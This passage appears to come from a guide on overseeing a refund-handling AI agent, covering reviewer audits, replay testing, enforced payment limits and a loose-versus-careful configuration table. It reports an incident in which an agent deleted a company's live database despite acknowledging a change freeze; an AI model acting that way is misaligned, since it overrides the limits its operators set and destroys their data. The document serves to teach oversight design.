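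The arithmetic holds only if the reviewers pay attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known mistakes into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would also give the shop the reviewer accuracy figure it needs for the cost rule.

Automated tests don't replace a person who checks the results. The agent in *When Errors Become Narratives* had 4,286 tests, and they kept passing during most of its silent failures. A person using the product like a customer found more of these failures than any other method did, so the team set aside 30 minutes a week for this.

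Before a changed model goes live, the provider can test it by replaying old cases. Every update to the customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) goes through such a replay, although the paper doesn't compare results with and without it. A new check can also run for a while without blocking anything. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a check for repetitive text raised a false alarm on its first day because about ten sources shared a star-rating field. The team fixed it the same day, and the next 26 days were clean.

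Testing should cover the limits as well as the model. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but no software enforced it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which recounts the incident, suggests asking which test would fail if somebody removed the enforcement. After every update, the shop could request a $201 refund in test mode and confirm that the payment software rejects it.

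When no reviewer answers, the agent needs a harmless fallback. In Chen's refund simulation, a large refund becomes a draft that waits for approval, and a change to an existing record becomes a preview. The simulation tested these fallbacks only together with the risk budget, so it can't show how much the fallbacks contributed on their own.

### The refund agent, configured twice

In the loose version, the manager keeps "Never ask", the $200 cap on each refund and the half page of instructions. In the careful version, the manager enters the cost of each outcome: $4 for a review, the amount paid for a wrong refund, and the price plus $5 for a wrong refusal. Payment software holds any refund that exceeds $100, comes more than 30 days after delivery, or would bring the total automatic refunds on one order above $100. A colleague audits 2% of the other cases, and unanswered requests stay open.

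This example assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate and the colleague is always right. The boots are worn but not faulty, the jacket is faulty, and the repeated claims and the claim for the gloves are false.

| Request | Loose version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| $10 laces in the wrong colour, day 5; agent 85% sure it should pay | Pays | Pays, because the threshold is 0.60 |
| $180 boots, day 41, in the evening; agent 92% sure it should pay | Pays | Holds the refund overnight; colleague refuses it |
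| $60 jacket, day 20; agent 80% sure it should refuse | Refuses | Escalates, because the threshold is 0.94; colleague pays |
| Four claims of $45 on one order; agent 95% sure each time | Pays $180 | Pays $90 and holds the last two; colleague refuses them |
| $40 gloves, day 12; agent 97% sure it should pay | Pays | Pays, with a 1 in 50 chance of an audit |

Mistakes in the loose version cost $465, including $60 borne by the jacket's buyer. In the careful version, mistakes cost $130 and four reviews add $16. These requests are hand-picked, so the difference is not a forecast. Most real requests look more like the laces, where the careful settings change nothing.

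These defaults and guardrails also have drawbacks. If the boots had been faulty, the loose version would have refunded the customer at once, while the careful one would have kept them waiting until morning and cost the shop $4. And the jacket's buyer gets a refund only because the manager entered the buyer's loss as well as the shop's.

A model change would affect the two versions differently. In the careful version, the holds on the boots and the repeated claims depend on the order record, so they would work with any model. The jacket decision still depends on the agent's confidence. If a new model reported 95% confidence instead of 80%, it would refuse the refund without asking anyone, and the shop would find out only from an audit or a replay of old cases.
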